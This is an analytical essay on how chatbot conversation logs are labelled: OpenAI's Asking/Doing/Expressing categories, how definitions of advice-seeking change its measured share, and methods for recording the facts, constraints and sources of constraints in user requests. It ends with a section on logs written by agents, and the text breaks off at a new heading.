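Signals classifies 100,000 messages a month from adults with personal ChatGPT accounts. It excludes business accounts, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) notes that it also excludes Codex, the company's coding agent. These exclusions make it undercount work-related use.

Signals also sorts messages into Asking, Doing and Expressing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for Doing at work as outside it, and that Asking is the largest category outside work. This compares use in two settings, so it doesn't show the shift over time that the title suggests. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that work, where Doing is more common, fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests.

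The first published figures showed the opposite of what that title suggests. In the 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues, 49% of messages were Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing. Among work messages, 56% were Doing. Asking and Doing were about level in mid-2024, but by July 2025 Asking had grown to 52% and Doing had shrunk.

The Asking category covers requests for both information and advice, as the warfarin question showed. The examples in the prompt include both "Who was president after Lincoln?" and a question about what to look for in a health plan. This is easy to miss in OpenAI's charts because the page where they appear, *Signals individual data* (2026), describes Asking as seeking "information or clarification" and doesn't mention advice.

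The definition of Expressing leaves out advice. It covers messages that are "neither asking for information, nor for the chatbot to perform a task". Another of the prompts that cipherself copied includes the example "My wife is mad at me, and I don't know what to do". This message contains no question or instruction, so a literal reader would label it Expressing, although most people would read it as a request for advice. A codebook could settle this by treating a stated problem followed by "I don't know what to do" as advice-seeking.

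### Why topics cannot separate information from advice

Since Asking can't be split, an auditor might look for advice in the topics instead. A separate prompt assigns each message one of 24 topics, including "unclear" and "other". OpenAI then groups these into broader topics. The newest shares come from *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) and, for multimedia, OpenAI's August release. The last column shows how each topic related to intent in the 2025 study.

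| Broad topic | What it includes | Share in 2026 | Intent in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | How-to advice, tutoring, creative ideas, health and fitness | 28.1% | About 70% Asking |
| Writing | Editing, drafting, translation, summaries, fiction | 21% | The largest source of Doing |
| Seeking information | Specific facts, products, recipes | About 20% | About 90% Asking |
| Multimedia | Making and analysing images, other media | 7.8% | About 80% Doing |
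| Technical help | Programming, calculation, data analysis | 4.6% (coding help) | Evenly split |
| Self-expression | Small talk, relationships, role-play | Not reported | Not reported |

The sample messages suggest that the first row, which Rijo calls "practical advice", is not the missing count of advice requests. Practical guidance includes "How do black holes work?", which is classed as tutoring, and a request to brainstorm names for a coffee shop. "How does eviction work?" would probably go there too. "Recommend a good laptop under $1000" is classed under products, which is part of seeking information, and the message from the man with the angry wife is in self-expression.

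As classified in the 2025 figures, Asking is divided about evenly between guidance and information. Practical guidance was 28.3% of all messages and about 70% Asking, so it accounts for about 20 of Asking's 49 percentage points. Seeking information was 21.3% of messages and about 90% Asking, which accounts for another 19. Other topics make up the remaining 10 or so. Tutoring, which is counted as guidance, was 10.2% of all messages. If 70% of it was Asking, like the rest of its group, counting it as information would change the balance from even to about two to one in favor of information. Moving questions like the laptop one from information to guidance would partly reverse that change, but the published totals aren't detailed enough to calculate by how much.

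Advice has yet another meaning in OpenAI's October data, where the labels describe the user's job, not the help requested. *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (OpenAI, 2026) sorts messages into 165 work activities drawn from a US government database of job tasks. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that decisions accounted for 21.6% of US work use, and that advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. The 2025 version of the prompt requires evidence that users are themselves trying to carry out the activity. A consultant who asks ChatGPT to polish recommendations to a client might therefore be counted under advice without having asked for any.

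Categories also change between releases. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses a classifier with 53 categories to measure how widely people use the assistant, and these can't be compared one for one with the 24 topics. Anyone following a trend has to check that the same classifier prompt produced the figures being compared.

### Why ChatGPT and Claude seemed to move in opposite directions

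OpenAI found that Doing was declining relative to Asking, but Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its assistant Claude, found a rise in "directive" conversations, in which users delegate a task completely. David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author of the OpenAI study, attributes the difference partly to different prompts but more to the choice of conversations. Anthropic classified only those it could match to job tasks, whereas OpenAI classified everything. Work messages are more likely to be Doing, so a sample of job tasks will contain more of it.

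A simple calculation supports his point. Suppose 56% of work messages and 28% of other messages are always Doing. When work makes up 51.6% of messages, Doing makes up 42% of the total. When work falls to 32.2%, Doing falls to 37%. That is a drop of five points even though nobody is using the assistant differently for either purpose, and a series limited to work messages would stay flat at 56%.

That explains how Doing could fall in one company's data and not in the other's, but not why delegation to Claude rose. Claude's users may have changed their habits, or the mix of job tasks may have shifted. The labels also measure different things. If someone spends an afternoon revising an essay with an assistant, almost every turn counts as Doing, but they have hardly delegated the essay.

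When programmers move coding work from ChatGPT to Codex, those requests leave OpenAI's sample, so ChatGPT users appear to want less done for them. This may partly explain why coding help fell to 4.6%.

### How much advice each definition finds

A study of how users express what they want found requests for advice in 0.93% of first messages in public collections of chatbot conversations, the lowest figure. In Frank Bold's log, the share was 35%. The table compares these figures with the other measures, some of which cover more than advice.

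| Source | What the label covers | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation study | Advice | First messages in public collections | 0.93% |
| Rijo | Advice as a work activity | US work use of ChatGPT | 9.0% |
| Ceron and colleagues | Analytical queries, including advice | User messages in four public collections | About 24% |
| Rijo | Practical guidance, including tutoring | Consumer ChatGPT requests | 28.1% |
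| Kuk and Harasta | What the user should do | Frank Bold queries | 35% |
| United Nations University | Information or advice (Asking) | ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study | 49% |
| Mohseni and Spanakis | Rights-and-options advice as the main request | Legal conversations | 52.1% |
| Mohseni and Spanakis | Any personalised or practical guidance | Legal conversations | 71.1% |

The 24% combines two of Ceron and colleagues' results: about 40% of user messages sought information, and 60% of those were analytical.

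Part of the spread comes from differences in who the users were and what they wanted. Frank Bold's legal-aid service attracts people with legal problems, while many people in public chat collections want a story or some code. Ceron and colleagues classified 56% of messages in WildChat, one of the four collections, as content creation, so its users would be expected to seek advice less often than Frank Bold's.

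The gap between 0.93% and 24% must come mostly from what each label includes, since "analytical" covers every comparison, prediction and set of instructions. Differences between users explain much less of it, because both figures come from public chat collections with a broadly similar mix of requests. First messages may differ from later ones, but hardly by a factor of about 26.

Mohseni and Spanakis's sample shows most clearly how the definition of advice affects its share, because the same conversations are counted under different rules. Advice is the main request in 52.1% of them. The share rises to 65.3% if how-to requests count as advice, and to 71.1% if the label covers any personalised or practical guidance. Counting only opening messages instead of whole conversations has an effect of similar size. In 305 of the 972 conversations that sought guidance, the user first asked for it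 after the opening message, so excluding these would lower the 71.1% to about 49%.

This helps with the comparison to Frank Bold, where every query was an opening message. Its 35% is much closer to 49% than to 71%. The remaining difference could come from different users, different labelling models, or the narrower definition, under which "Can my landlord evict me for this?" may have been classed as information. The published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

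Ceron and colleagues' hand-labelled set suggests that the definition could explain much of it. Of their 247 legal queries, 152 were labelled factoid and only 95 (38%) analytical, even though "analytical" is meant to include all personal advice. A yes-or-no question about someone's rights can look like a request for a single verifiable fact. The set was not a random sample of legal queries, so the 38% is weak evidence of how often people ask for legal advice.

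Differences are smaller in comparisons that use the same label. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) puts Doing at around 45% of work use in India in November 2025, compared with 56% of work messages worldwide in the earlier study. This 11-point gap reflects differences in both country and date, and is half the 22-point gap between two ways of counting guidance in the same legal conversations.

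An auditor comparing two services can separate differences in definition from differences between users by labelling a sample from each log with both codebooks. Suppose service A reports 35% advice and service B reports 52%, each under its own codebook. If labelling A's sample with B's codebook gives 50%, then 15 of the 17 points come from the definition and 2 from the users. The auditor should also label B's sample with A's codebook, because the split can depend on which codebook is used. If that gives 36%, the users again account for very little. If it gives 48%, the codebooks differ far more on A's requests than on B's, and the auditor should read the messages they label differently before deciding whether B's users really seek more advice.

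## Recording the facts users give and the constraints they set

An auditor who knows only that someone wants advice can't tell how much that person explained or what sort of answer they asked for. Frank Bold's yes-or-no labels add little, because one stray detail gets the same label as a full case history, and a word limit gets the same label as a demand for favourable precedents.

An auditor can instead record each stated fact and output constraint as a separate entry, in the user's own words, rather than marking only whether the user gave any. The auditor also labels each constraint by type, such as length or format, and by firmness, meaning whether the user presents it as a requirement or a preference. This takes longer, but the auditor can easily reduce the list to a yes or no later and couldn't rebuild the list from a yes or no.

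### One request, taken apart

Here is an invented message: "We're moving to Leeds in September with a toddler and no car. Which three areas should we look at, under £1,200 a month and ideally near a park? My partner doesn't know the city, so make it a table she can follow, with the travel time to the station for each. Keep it neutral, she thinks I've already decided."

It states five facts: the move in September, the toddler, the lack of a car, the partner's unfamiliarity with Leeds, and her suspicion that the user has already decided. It also sets seven constraints.

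| User's words | Type | Firmness |
|---|---|---|
| "three areas" | Length | Firm |
| "under £1,200 a month" | Selection criterion | Firm |
| "ideally near a park" | Selection criterion | Soft |
| "a table" | Format | Firm |
| "she can follow" | Audience | Firm |
| "with the travel time to the station" | Content | Firm |
| "Keep it neutral" | Tone | Firm |

A selection criterion limits what the assistant may recommend. Kuk and Harasta's control code covered only structure and format, so under a strict reading the budget would not have counted as a constraint, even though it is probably the requirement this family cares about most.

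A labeller can tell a fact from a constraint by asking whether an answer could break it. The budget is a constraint, because an answer that suggests an area where rents start at £1,500 breaks it. The family's lack of a car is a fact, which an answer can ignore but not break. An answer that suggests a suburb with no bus service might satisfy all seven constraints and still be useless to the family, and an auditor who had recorded only the constraints would count it as a success.

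"No car" stays a fact, though some labellers will want to turn it into a constraint such as "must have good public transport". That would break the rule against guessing, because the family may cycle everywhere. Keeping the user's words also makes mistakes easier to see. If GPT-4o did treat facts such as "no written lease" as constraints in Frank Bold's log, anyone reading a list of the quoted constraints would soon notice.

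Labellers have to take a constraint's firmness from its wording. "Ideally" and "if possible" mark a preference, and a plain instruction counts as firm. This rule is crude, since the user might be happy with four areas, but a labeller who tries to judge how much the user minds will be guessing again.

### Where the types come from

Researchers have drawn up many lists of constraint types, mostly to test whether models follow instructions. Early tests favoured constraints that software could check, such as a word count. IFEval, a well-known 2023 example, has 541 artificial tasks that a program scores by fixed rules.

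*We Need Structured Output* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 51 people at a large technology company about when they needed to constrain a model's output. The respondents, mostly software engineers, supplied 134 cases. About 26% of the cases called for a standard or custom format, 24% for a choice from a fixed list of options, 16% for valid JSON (a data format that programs can read) and another 16% for a particular length. Only 7% concerned style, tone or persona. This mix reflects the respondents' need for output that their programs could read. A sentence of friendly explanation after the word "Positive", for example, could interfere with the program's next step. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people who simply chat with an assistant may want other things.

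The survey also asked how closely the output had to match each constraint. Most respondents called length and style approximate and everything else exact. But one respondent wanted text of at most 100 characters so it would be a valid title for a YouTube Short, and 105 characters would presumably be no use. The record should therefore include both a constraint's type and how strictly the user means it, since the first doesn't determine the second.

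A list based on ordinary users came from Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *WildIFEval*. They took first messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had a language model split each one into its constraints. The result was 7,523 tasks with an average of 3.25 constraints each, which they sorted into eight types:

- things to include or avoid
- what to focus on
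- length
- format and structure
- style and tone
- a persona or role for the assistant
- how to edit an existing text
- general quality, such as accuracy or clarity.

The most common types were the two about content, which cover what to include or avoid and what to focus on. This is nearly the reverse of the engineers' priorities, and an auditor of a general-purpose assistant should expect something closer to the users' pattern. The results don't show how often people set constraints, because Lior and colleagues removed coding requests and then kept only the 10% of messages that a model rated most likely to contain them.

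They also tested 14 models on these tasks. The models had the most trouble with length, then format, but they usually focused on what the user asked for. Even strong models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3, broke at least one constraint in 25% to 30% of tasks. Newer models probably do better, but an auditor who has recorded the type of each constraint can check whether models still fail on the same types.

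Published lists place audience in different categories. Lior and colleagues use "suitable for high school students" as an example of style and tone, whereas *EIFBENCH* (2025) puts audience under "situation", with background information. Audience should be its own type in an audit because it often reveals that someone other than the user will rely on the answer.

They also differ in how detailed they are. *SEIF* (2026) has at least 23 types, with separate ones for sentence counts, capitalisation and imitation of a named author. With that many types, most audits would have many nearly empty categories. *One Battle After Another* (2025) uses 12 groups and separates objective constraints, such as length, from subjective ones, such as style. Separating the two helps with planning, because a program can count words but someone has to judge whether a table of Leeds suburbs is neutral.

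*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) uses only four types of constraint: linguistic guidelines, style, format and numerical limits. It leaves out content constraints, partly because they were harder to extract from conversations. That is reasonable for a test that needs clear verdicts. But its constraints come from the same public collection as Lior and colleagues', where content constraints were the most common. An auditor who used only these four types would therefore miss much of what users ask for.

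### How people phrase requests for advice

Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, recorded requests in roughly this way on a large scale. Automatic filters reduced 1,768,604 English first messages from three public collections (WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat) to 535,612 candidates. GPT-4o mini accepted 16,447 of these, only 0.93% of the original messages, as requests for help with a real personal decision. The researchers excluded healthcare because models' safety measures distort the replies.

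The filters may have missed as many requests as they found. They rejected about 1.23 million messages. In samples of these, between 0.4% and 1.6% were requests for advice, depending on the collection, which would mean roughly 5,000 to 20,000 missed requests. If those were included, advice would make up between 1.2% and 2% of first messages. Baek and colleagues suspect that their method favours people who ask explicitly.

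Claude Haiku 4.5 then listed the spans in each message, which are stretches of text that each express one preference, requirement or fact. It labelled each span's firmness as hard, soft or open, or as an "exemplar" where the user points to an example, and scored its specificity from 1 to 5. It noted whether the span contained a number, named a brand or described the user's situation, and whether a buyer could check the quality in question before buying, as with a laptop's memory, or only by using the product, as with comfort. For the whole message, it counted features such as hedges, commands and named alternatives.

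The researchers turned these labels into 19 numerical features and ran a factor analysis, a method that finds features that rise and fall together and replaces each group with a single score. They kept a factor only if it accounted for more variation than its counterpart in random data. Six factors passed:

- specificity, or how precise and firm the requirements are
- density, or the number of spans relative to the length of the message
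- named alternatives, such as brands and examples
- checkable requirements, or how firmly the user sets conditions such as price
- self-disclosure, or how much the user says about their own situation
- length, on which long descriptions score high and short commands low.

Self-disclosure and length are the least stable of the six factors. When Baek and colleagues compared WildChat with LMSYS, these two had similarity scores of about 0.82 and 0.81, where 1 means the same pattern. The other four scored about 0.97 or more. Shuffled data averaged 0.38, so even the two lower scores reflect more than chance.

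The researchers then clustered the WildChat messages into six styles based on their scores and applied the same styles to the other collections. Haiku also labelled the assistants' replies without seeing the messages that prompted them. The reply rates below combine all three collections.

| Style | Typical message | Share of WildChat | Reply gave a direct answer | Reply asked for clarification |
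|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Middling on most factors | 16% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Open-asker | Few checkable requirements | 15% | 55% | 7.4% |
| Specifier | Detailed requirements | 26% | 59% | 6.8% |
| Named-comparer | Compact, with brands or examples | 14% | 58% | 7.4% |
| Long-form, low-density | A lot of text with few spans | 16% | 19% | 8.1% |
| Vague and situated | A vague request with some personal background | 14% | 44% | 11.9% |

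### Long messages that say little

The long, low-density messages had by far the worst results. Replies to them recommended 0.8 options on average, compared with 4.0 for the baseline style. In one published example, the owner of an Indian fertility hospital describes the main doctor's experience and success rate at length before mentioning a patient in Canada, and only indirectly asks for advice.

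Baek and colleagues don't regard the short list of options as a failure, since a user who states few requirements gives the model little to match. They object that the assistants usually neither answered nor asked what the user needed. Clarifying questions were only 1.4 percentage points more common than for the baseline style, and the difference could be due to chance after controlling for other influences (p = 0.11). In LMSYS alone, the assistants asked somewhat more often.

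Vague and situated messages, such as "I'm 60 years old and haven't achieved anything", scored slightly lower still on specificity, yet assistants asked clarifying questions in 11.9% of cases. Baek and colleagues conclude that the response depends on how users present the missing information: a short, personal and obviously vague message prompts a question, while a long description hides the need for one. This is plausible, but the long messages also score much lower on density, so the two styles differ in more than presentation.

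The gap in direct answers survived a series of checks:

- Length. When the researchers divided messages into five bands by length, the long-form style trailed the baseline by 30 to 48 points in every band.
- Topic. It trailed in all seven broad topics, by 19 to 54 points.
- Stray tasks. Among the 59% of long-form messages that contained a question mark, the direct-answer rate was 20%, almost the same as for the whole style.
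- Everything at once. The gap remained when they controlled together for topic, length, collection and the model that replied.

These checks rule out several simple explanations, but the headline comparison of 19% with 67% still exaggerates the problem somewhat. The 67% is the rate for "Baseline", which is just one of the styles and has the highest rate of direct answers. The rate for all messages outside the long-form style is about 57%.

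Some of the long-form messages may also not be requests for advice. About 42% of them fall under "other and general", a catch-all topic that includes requests to write arguments and summaries. An assistant that writes a good summary may well still get a "no" for direct answers, because it hasn't recommended anything. Filtering for messages with a question mark won't reliably exclude such tasks. Among personal decisions, where these tasks should be rarest, the rate of direct answers was 45% for the long-form style and 71% for the baseline. That 26-point gap is substantial, but about half the size of the headline gap.

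The human check on the replies gave mixed results. Two people labelled replies to 25 baseline and 30 long-form messages, among others. One found direct answers in 100% of replies to baseline messages and 43% of replies to long-form ones, but the other found them in 92% and 93%. Baek and colleagues write that the contrast appeared under both annotators, but for direct answers it appeared under only one. They explain that the other annotator had read the definition loosely. Both annotators found that replies to long-form messages covered checkable qualities, such as price, less often.

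Nobody checked the labels on the users' messages, a more serious gap because the styles depend on them. If Haiku tends to miss facts in long texts, long texts will look poor in information whatever they contain. Baek and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and two details suggest it deserves attention. In another published example of the long-form style, a student asks for a plan to pass India's engineering entrance exams and lists an age, a town and a type of school, which are facts a good plan would use. The style also includes 143 messages of only 3 to 14 tokens.

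To test whether the scores respond sensibly to edits, the researchers had a model rewrite real messages, for instance by padding them with filler, and predicted the effects in advance. Padding lowered density by about two standard deviations and hardly changed self-disclosure. Five of the six factor names passed such tests and one failed. The padding result shows that the extractor detects added filler, but it doesn't show that the extractor can find the facts in a rambling message from a real user.

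The boundaries between the styles are also soft. When Baek and colleagues repeated the clustering on resampled data, agreement between versions averaged 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. They also capped the number of styles at six, and the statistical fit kept improving with more than six. A rerun with a stricter extractor, Claude Opus 4.8, raised the agreement to 0.79 but merged some of the original factors and split others. The researchers don't defend the six styles as distinct types, and an auditor has little reason to adopt them.

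An auditor who already has a list of the facts and constraints in each message can divide the message's word count by the number of entries and read the messages with the most words per entry. This is more useful than picking out messages by length alone. A word-count threshold set to catch 80% of messages in the long-form style would also flag about 12% of other messages. Since the other styles are much more common, about half of the flagged messages would be false alarms. That is tolerable if someone is going to read the flagged messages anyway.

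### When the facts are there but not enough of them

A message can contain many facts but omit the most important one. This is clearest in the LexPilot pilot, in which 16 students, in two groups of eight, described court cases from memory. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 cases that each depended on two disputed points, and legal experts identified the key detail for each point. Each student wrote about all 50 cases, so each group produced 400 messages.

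| Key details in the message | Students without legal training | Law students |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 79 | 24 |
| One | 97 | 59 |
| Both | 224 | 317 |
| Share of all key details | 68.1% | 86.6% |

A yes-or-no label for whether a message gives facts would presumably be "yes" for nearly all 800 messages. Yet 44% of the messages from students without legal training lacked at least one detail that the case depended on, as did 21% of those from law students. With only eight people in each group, one or two careless writers could shift these figures considerably.

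In one message, a user siding with the plaintiff described a dispute over 500 bundles of cornstalks. The user said that someone called Chen had let sheep eat the crops, that the plaintiff had taken a sheep in return, and that both had signed a document after the police mediated. Chen then took the cornstalks, and the plaintiff wanted to sue for their value. The user gave the price per bundle but not the terms of the document, and if those terms gave the cornstalks to Chen, the plaintiff may have no case. The model Kimi-K2.5 replied that the plaintiff could "absolutely sue".

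Zhang and colleagues knew which details mattered because they had the courts' judgments, but an auditor has only the user's account. A subject expert would therefore have to write a checklist for each common kind of request. A checklist for eviction questions might include the date of the notice, the type of lease and the landlord's stated reason. Labellers could then record which items the user left out.

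Asking a model to judge whether a user has given enough detail is less promising without a checklist. In LexPilot's main test, ten models tried to identify which of 864 simulated consultations were incomplete, after half had key details removed. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.72, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5. The missing details also affected its predictions of the courts' verdicts. Its agreement with the actual verdicts was 0.43 with the incomplete versions and 0.65 with the complete ones, where 0 is chance.

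Real health conversations contain similar omissions. For *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected about 11,000 health conversations, with 25,000 user messages, from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Working with clinicians, they wrote separate codes for giving context, such as symptoms or medical history, and for requesting information. A message could have several codes. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the codes, and a human annotator judged 84% of its labels correct at the middle level of detail. Requests for information were almost four times as common as any other kind of interaction.

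Because the codes record context and requests separately, an auditor can search for conversations in which the user asked for a diagnosis or treatment before giving their medical history. In one, a user asked how to lower a lab value and then mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done about it, so the advice given before that was presumably useless.

Paruchuri and colleagues present these as case studies and don't estimate how common they are. The search would undercount them because it finds only users who later supplied the missing fact. In 55% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so the search couldn't detect an omission there.

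Some statements that look like facts are the user's own theories. About 23% of the messages about treatments were leading questions, which asked whether a particular treatment would work rather than which treatment would be best. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of these and agreed that 18 proposed an inappropriate treatment. An auditor should record the proposed treatment as the user's suggestion, separately from the facts. Otherwise, an assistant that agrees with a bad idea would get credit for taking the user's facts into account.

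### Constraints set outside the first message

Users often add constraints after seeing an answer, so an auditor who reads only first messages will mislabel many requests as open-ended. Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, studied 250,000 writing sessions from Bing Copilot and 68,000 from WildChat. Restating or expanding the request, changing the style and adding content were among the most common follow-ups, and each appeared in roughly 18% to 30% of sessions. These rates don't apply to writing requests in general, because the study included only sessions with at least two user messages, which leaves out users who stopped after the first draft.

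Constraints from several messages can accumulate or replace one another, so the record should show when the user set each one and whether it still holds. If a user asks for 200 words and then says "actually, 100", only the 100-word constraint still holds. If a user asks for no bullet points and later says "I said no bullet points", the second message repeats the existing constraint rather than adding a new one.

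Repetitions like that are probably common in long conversations. Canaverde and colleagues tested eleven models in simulated conversations of 50 turns. When the user set a single constraint at the start, the rate at which models followed it fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. When the user added constraints one at a time, up to three, the rate of following all of them fell by 63%. Counting each reminder as a new constraint would overstate how many constraints users set, especially in conversations where the assistant often failed to follow them.

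Templates can add constraints that the user may hardly have considered. People copy prompts from colleagues and websites, and a copied prompt for a cover letter might already specify a confident tone, three paragraphs and no clichés. Identical wording in messages from different people is a good sign of a template. Lior and colleagues found 15 constraints that each appeared word for word in more than 40 tasks, and kept only a sample of each so that they would not distort the results. An auditor could keep every copy, since the assistant has to follow the constraints whoever wrote them, but mark them as copied and exclude them from any claim about how people express their needs.

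Other constraints never appear in the conversation. Many assistants let users save preferences, such as "I'm vegetarian" or "always answer in Spanish". A user with both saved can type "dinner ideas?" and get a suitable answer, but the logged message contains neither the fact nor the constraint. Some services have buttons or sliders for length and tone, and Liu and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred such controls to writing out their constraints. If the log doesn't store these settings with each request, the auditor should at least find out how many users have them.

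Organisations that build a service on a model add their own instructions, as Frank Bold did with its system message. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) analysed prompts that developers had written into software and found that only 18.2% of the instructions stated the central task. The rest gave supporting guidance, such as on style, restrictions and format. Users of such software may therefore get answers shaped by many constraints even when they set none themselves.

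Each entry therefore needs to record its source, which may be the user's current message, an earlier one, a template, a saved setting or the operator. Suppose a bank's assistant has instructions to answer in no more than 80 words, and many customers ask it to explain a fee in more detail. An auditor who sees only short answers and dissatisfied users might blame the model. If the entry shows that the bank set the limit, the auditor can tell the bank to change it.

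## Extending the labels to an assistant used for many tasks

Kuk and Harasta could delete the question about flying from New York to Prague because Frank Bold's service existed for legal problems. On a general-purpose assistant no topic is out of scope, so an auditor has to label that question too, along with the poems, the homework and the messages that just say "hi". Definitions that work on a legal-aid form are hard to apply here because some messages fit no label, others need several, and "facts" means something different for a tenant than for a programmer. Agent use adds another difficulty, since software writes most of the log.

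### Messages that fit no label

Shelby and colleagues reproduce part of a conversation in which the user turned down an offer of help, asked "can we just chat?" and carried on for 41 turns. The user wanted no information, advice, instructions or finished work. Taken literally, Frank Bold's scheme would count the chat as advice-seeking, because it treats anything that does not ask for information as asking what the user should do. A scheme with only two labels always has a default like this, though hardly anyone would notice it on a legal-aid service.

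Role-play is harder to classify. In a text adventure, the user types "go north" and the assistant describes the next room. A labeller could call each move a task, since the assistant has to write something, but then one player who makes 200 moves would count as much as 200 people who each ask for one letter.

Pasted text causes a different problem. A request to correct an email is plainly a task, but the email may contain questions, names and facts unrelated to the user. Frank Bold's scheme counted a document about the user's situation as facts, which was reasonable when nearly everyone was asking about their own case. On a general-purpose assistant, the person who pastes a medical letter may be the patient's translator, so the facts in the letter may not describe the user.

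Shelby and colleagues therefore separate "user-provided content", the material the assistant has to work on, from "background information", which describes the user or the task. They acknowledge that the two can be hard to tell apart when people discuss their relationships. If someone pastes a partner's text message and asks what it meant, the message is both material to analyse and information about the user's life. The auditor can then record both labels.

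### Several requests in one message

A message can also combine a request with instructions about how to carry it out. In one example from Shelby and colleagues, the user asks the assistant to act as a 17th-century pirate and "please" compare a galleon and a frigate using bullet points. They label the persona, the bullet points, the politeness and the comparison separately. Only the comparison is the help the user wants. The persona and the bullet points are output constraints, and an auditor looking for unmet needs can ignore the "please".

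When a message contains several requests, it can have several labels, as in Mohseni and Spanakis's scheme, but each constraint then needs to be linked to the request it applies to. In the invented message "Explain what a break clause is, then write to my landlord to use mine, in under 100 words," the limit presumably applies to the letter. If the record attaches the limit to the whole message, an assistant that gives a 150-word explanation and a 90-word letter will seem to have broken it.

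Roy Chowdhury and Garimella instead gave each conversation one topic, because labelling every message in 202,590 conversations would have cost too much. The classifier judged the topic from the last message or, in conversations of more than ten messages, from the eleventh, with up to ten earlier messages as context. They argue that people usually open a new session for a new task. That is plausible, but when a conversation covers two topics, the label depends on which one is being discussed at that message, and the other isn't counted.

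### Labels that change meaning between domains

In a legal question, the stated facts are details such as the date of an eviction notice. In a coding request, the user may give an error message, a program's version and 50 lines of code. These are literally details of the user's situation, so a labeller could mark nearly every coding request as stating facts.

The share of messages that state facts would then depend largely on how many programmers use the service. Suppose 95% of coding messages count as stating facts and 30% of all others do, roughly the share in Frank Bold's log. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that programming made up 7.6% of the conversations their Indian participants donated, but 34.4% of those from Indian users in the public WildChat collection. Under these assumptions, 35% of the first group's messages would state facts and 52% of the second group's. The difference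 would come only from the amount of coding, but an auditor might conclude that WildChat's users reveal much more about themselves.

The definition of advice-seeking covers both "Should I use a list or a dictionary here?" and "Should I stop taking warfarin?", because in both cases the user wants help with a decision. A count of advice-seeking requests on a general-purpose assistant is therefore a poor guide to how many people rely on it for something serious, unless the auditor breaks the count down by topic.

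Constraints have the same difficulty. In a request for a watercolour of a red fox in the snow, almost every word limits the output, so removing the constraints leaves little of the request. A programmer's "must run on Python 3.8" applies to the program, not to the assistant's explanation of it. A request for a poem on any subject is open-ended, but this is no cause for concern, even if Kuk and Harasta are right to worry about open-ended legal questions.

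More detailed definitions can deal with some of this. The auditor could record facts in three separate categories: personal circumstances, technical context (such as the error message) and material to work on. Only the first would count towards claims about how much people disclose, but the auditor could still use the other two to check whether the assistant had what it needed.

### When software writes most of the messages

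An agent is an assistant that carries out a job in many steps, such as opening files, running commands and reading the results. Each step can leave an entry in the log. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and each prompt set off around ten actions on average, sometimes more than 100. If each prompt and each action left one entry, the log of such a session would have about 44 entries, of which the user wrote about four.

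Labelling every entry would badly distort the counts. If a developer types "fix the login bug", the agent may search the code, edit a file, write a test and summarise what it changed. A classifier that labelled each step separately could record four requests (for information, an edit, new code and a summary) when the developer made only one.

Published figures already show this effect. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) explains that Claude Code splits coding work into small calls to the API, the interface through which other software uses the model, and that Anthropic's classifier labels each call as a distinct task. Coding's share of API traffic grew between November 2025 and February 2026, but the share of the ten most common tasks stayed roughly flat because the coding calls fell into many categories. A reader who saw only the flat figure could conclude that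 API customers were using Claude for as wide a range of work as before.

Counting only what people typed can also skew an audit. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post or article contained a single human prompt. In chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the median was 13 rounds of back-and-forth. An auditor who counted user messages would give articles from chat and Cowork about 13 times the weight of those from Claude Code, although the requests were similar.

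Claims about agents also depend on the unit counted. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' tool calls through the public API. A tool call is one instruction from the model to another program. A coding job can need dozens of tool calls and a restaurant booking only a few, so software engineering could account for far less than half of requests.

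People also use chat and the API differently, so a combined figure would describe neither. Anthropic found in its January 2026 edition that people were learning something, revising their work or getting feedback in just over half of conversations on Claude's website, while automated use dominated API traffic.

The record needs to show whether a person, an agent or a customer's program wrote each entry. The auditor can then label only the requests that people wrote, and keep the agent's steps as evidence of what the assistant did. Similarly, Anthropic's coding study gives each interactive session one of nine labels, such as building something new or fixing something broken. It excludes sessions that ran without a person, which Anthropic acknowledges are a substantial share of activity.

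For an audit of needs and misuse, that exclusion would be a serious gap. Anthropic names two automated uses whose shares of API traffic at least doubled in the three months to February: sales outreach, such as drafting cold emails, and monitoring markets and proposing trades. A person requested the work each of these programs does, but that request may appear only in the standing instructions sent with every call. The auditor can label those instructions once per program. A program that drafts 10,000 emails then counts as one request, with its 10,000 calls recorded as volume.

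Another option is to label what the assistant produced. Anthropic now sorts conversations into more than 30 types by their main output, and identified an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. The most common were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). This method works equally well whether a conversation has one prompt or 13, but it is a poor substitute for labelling the request when an auditor is looking for unmet needs. If a user asked whether to appeal and got an account of how appeals work, the conversation would be labelled an explanation, as if the user had asked for one.

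### Google's Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions

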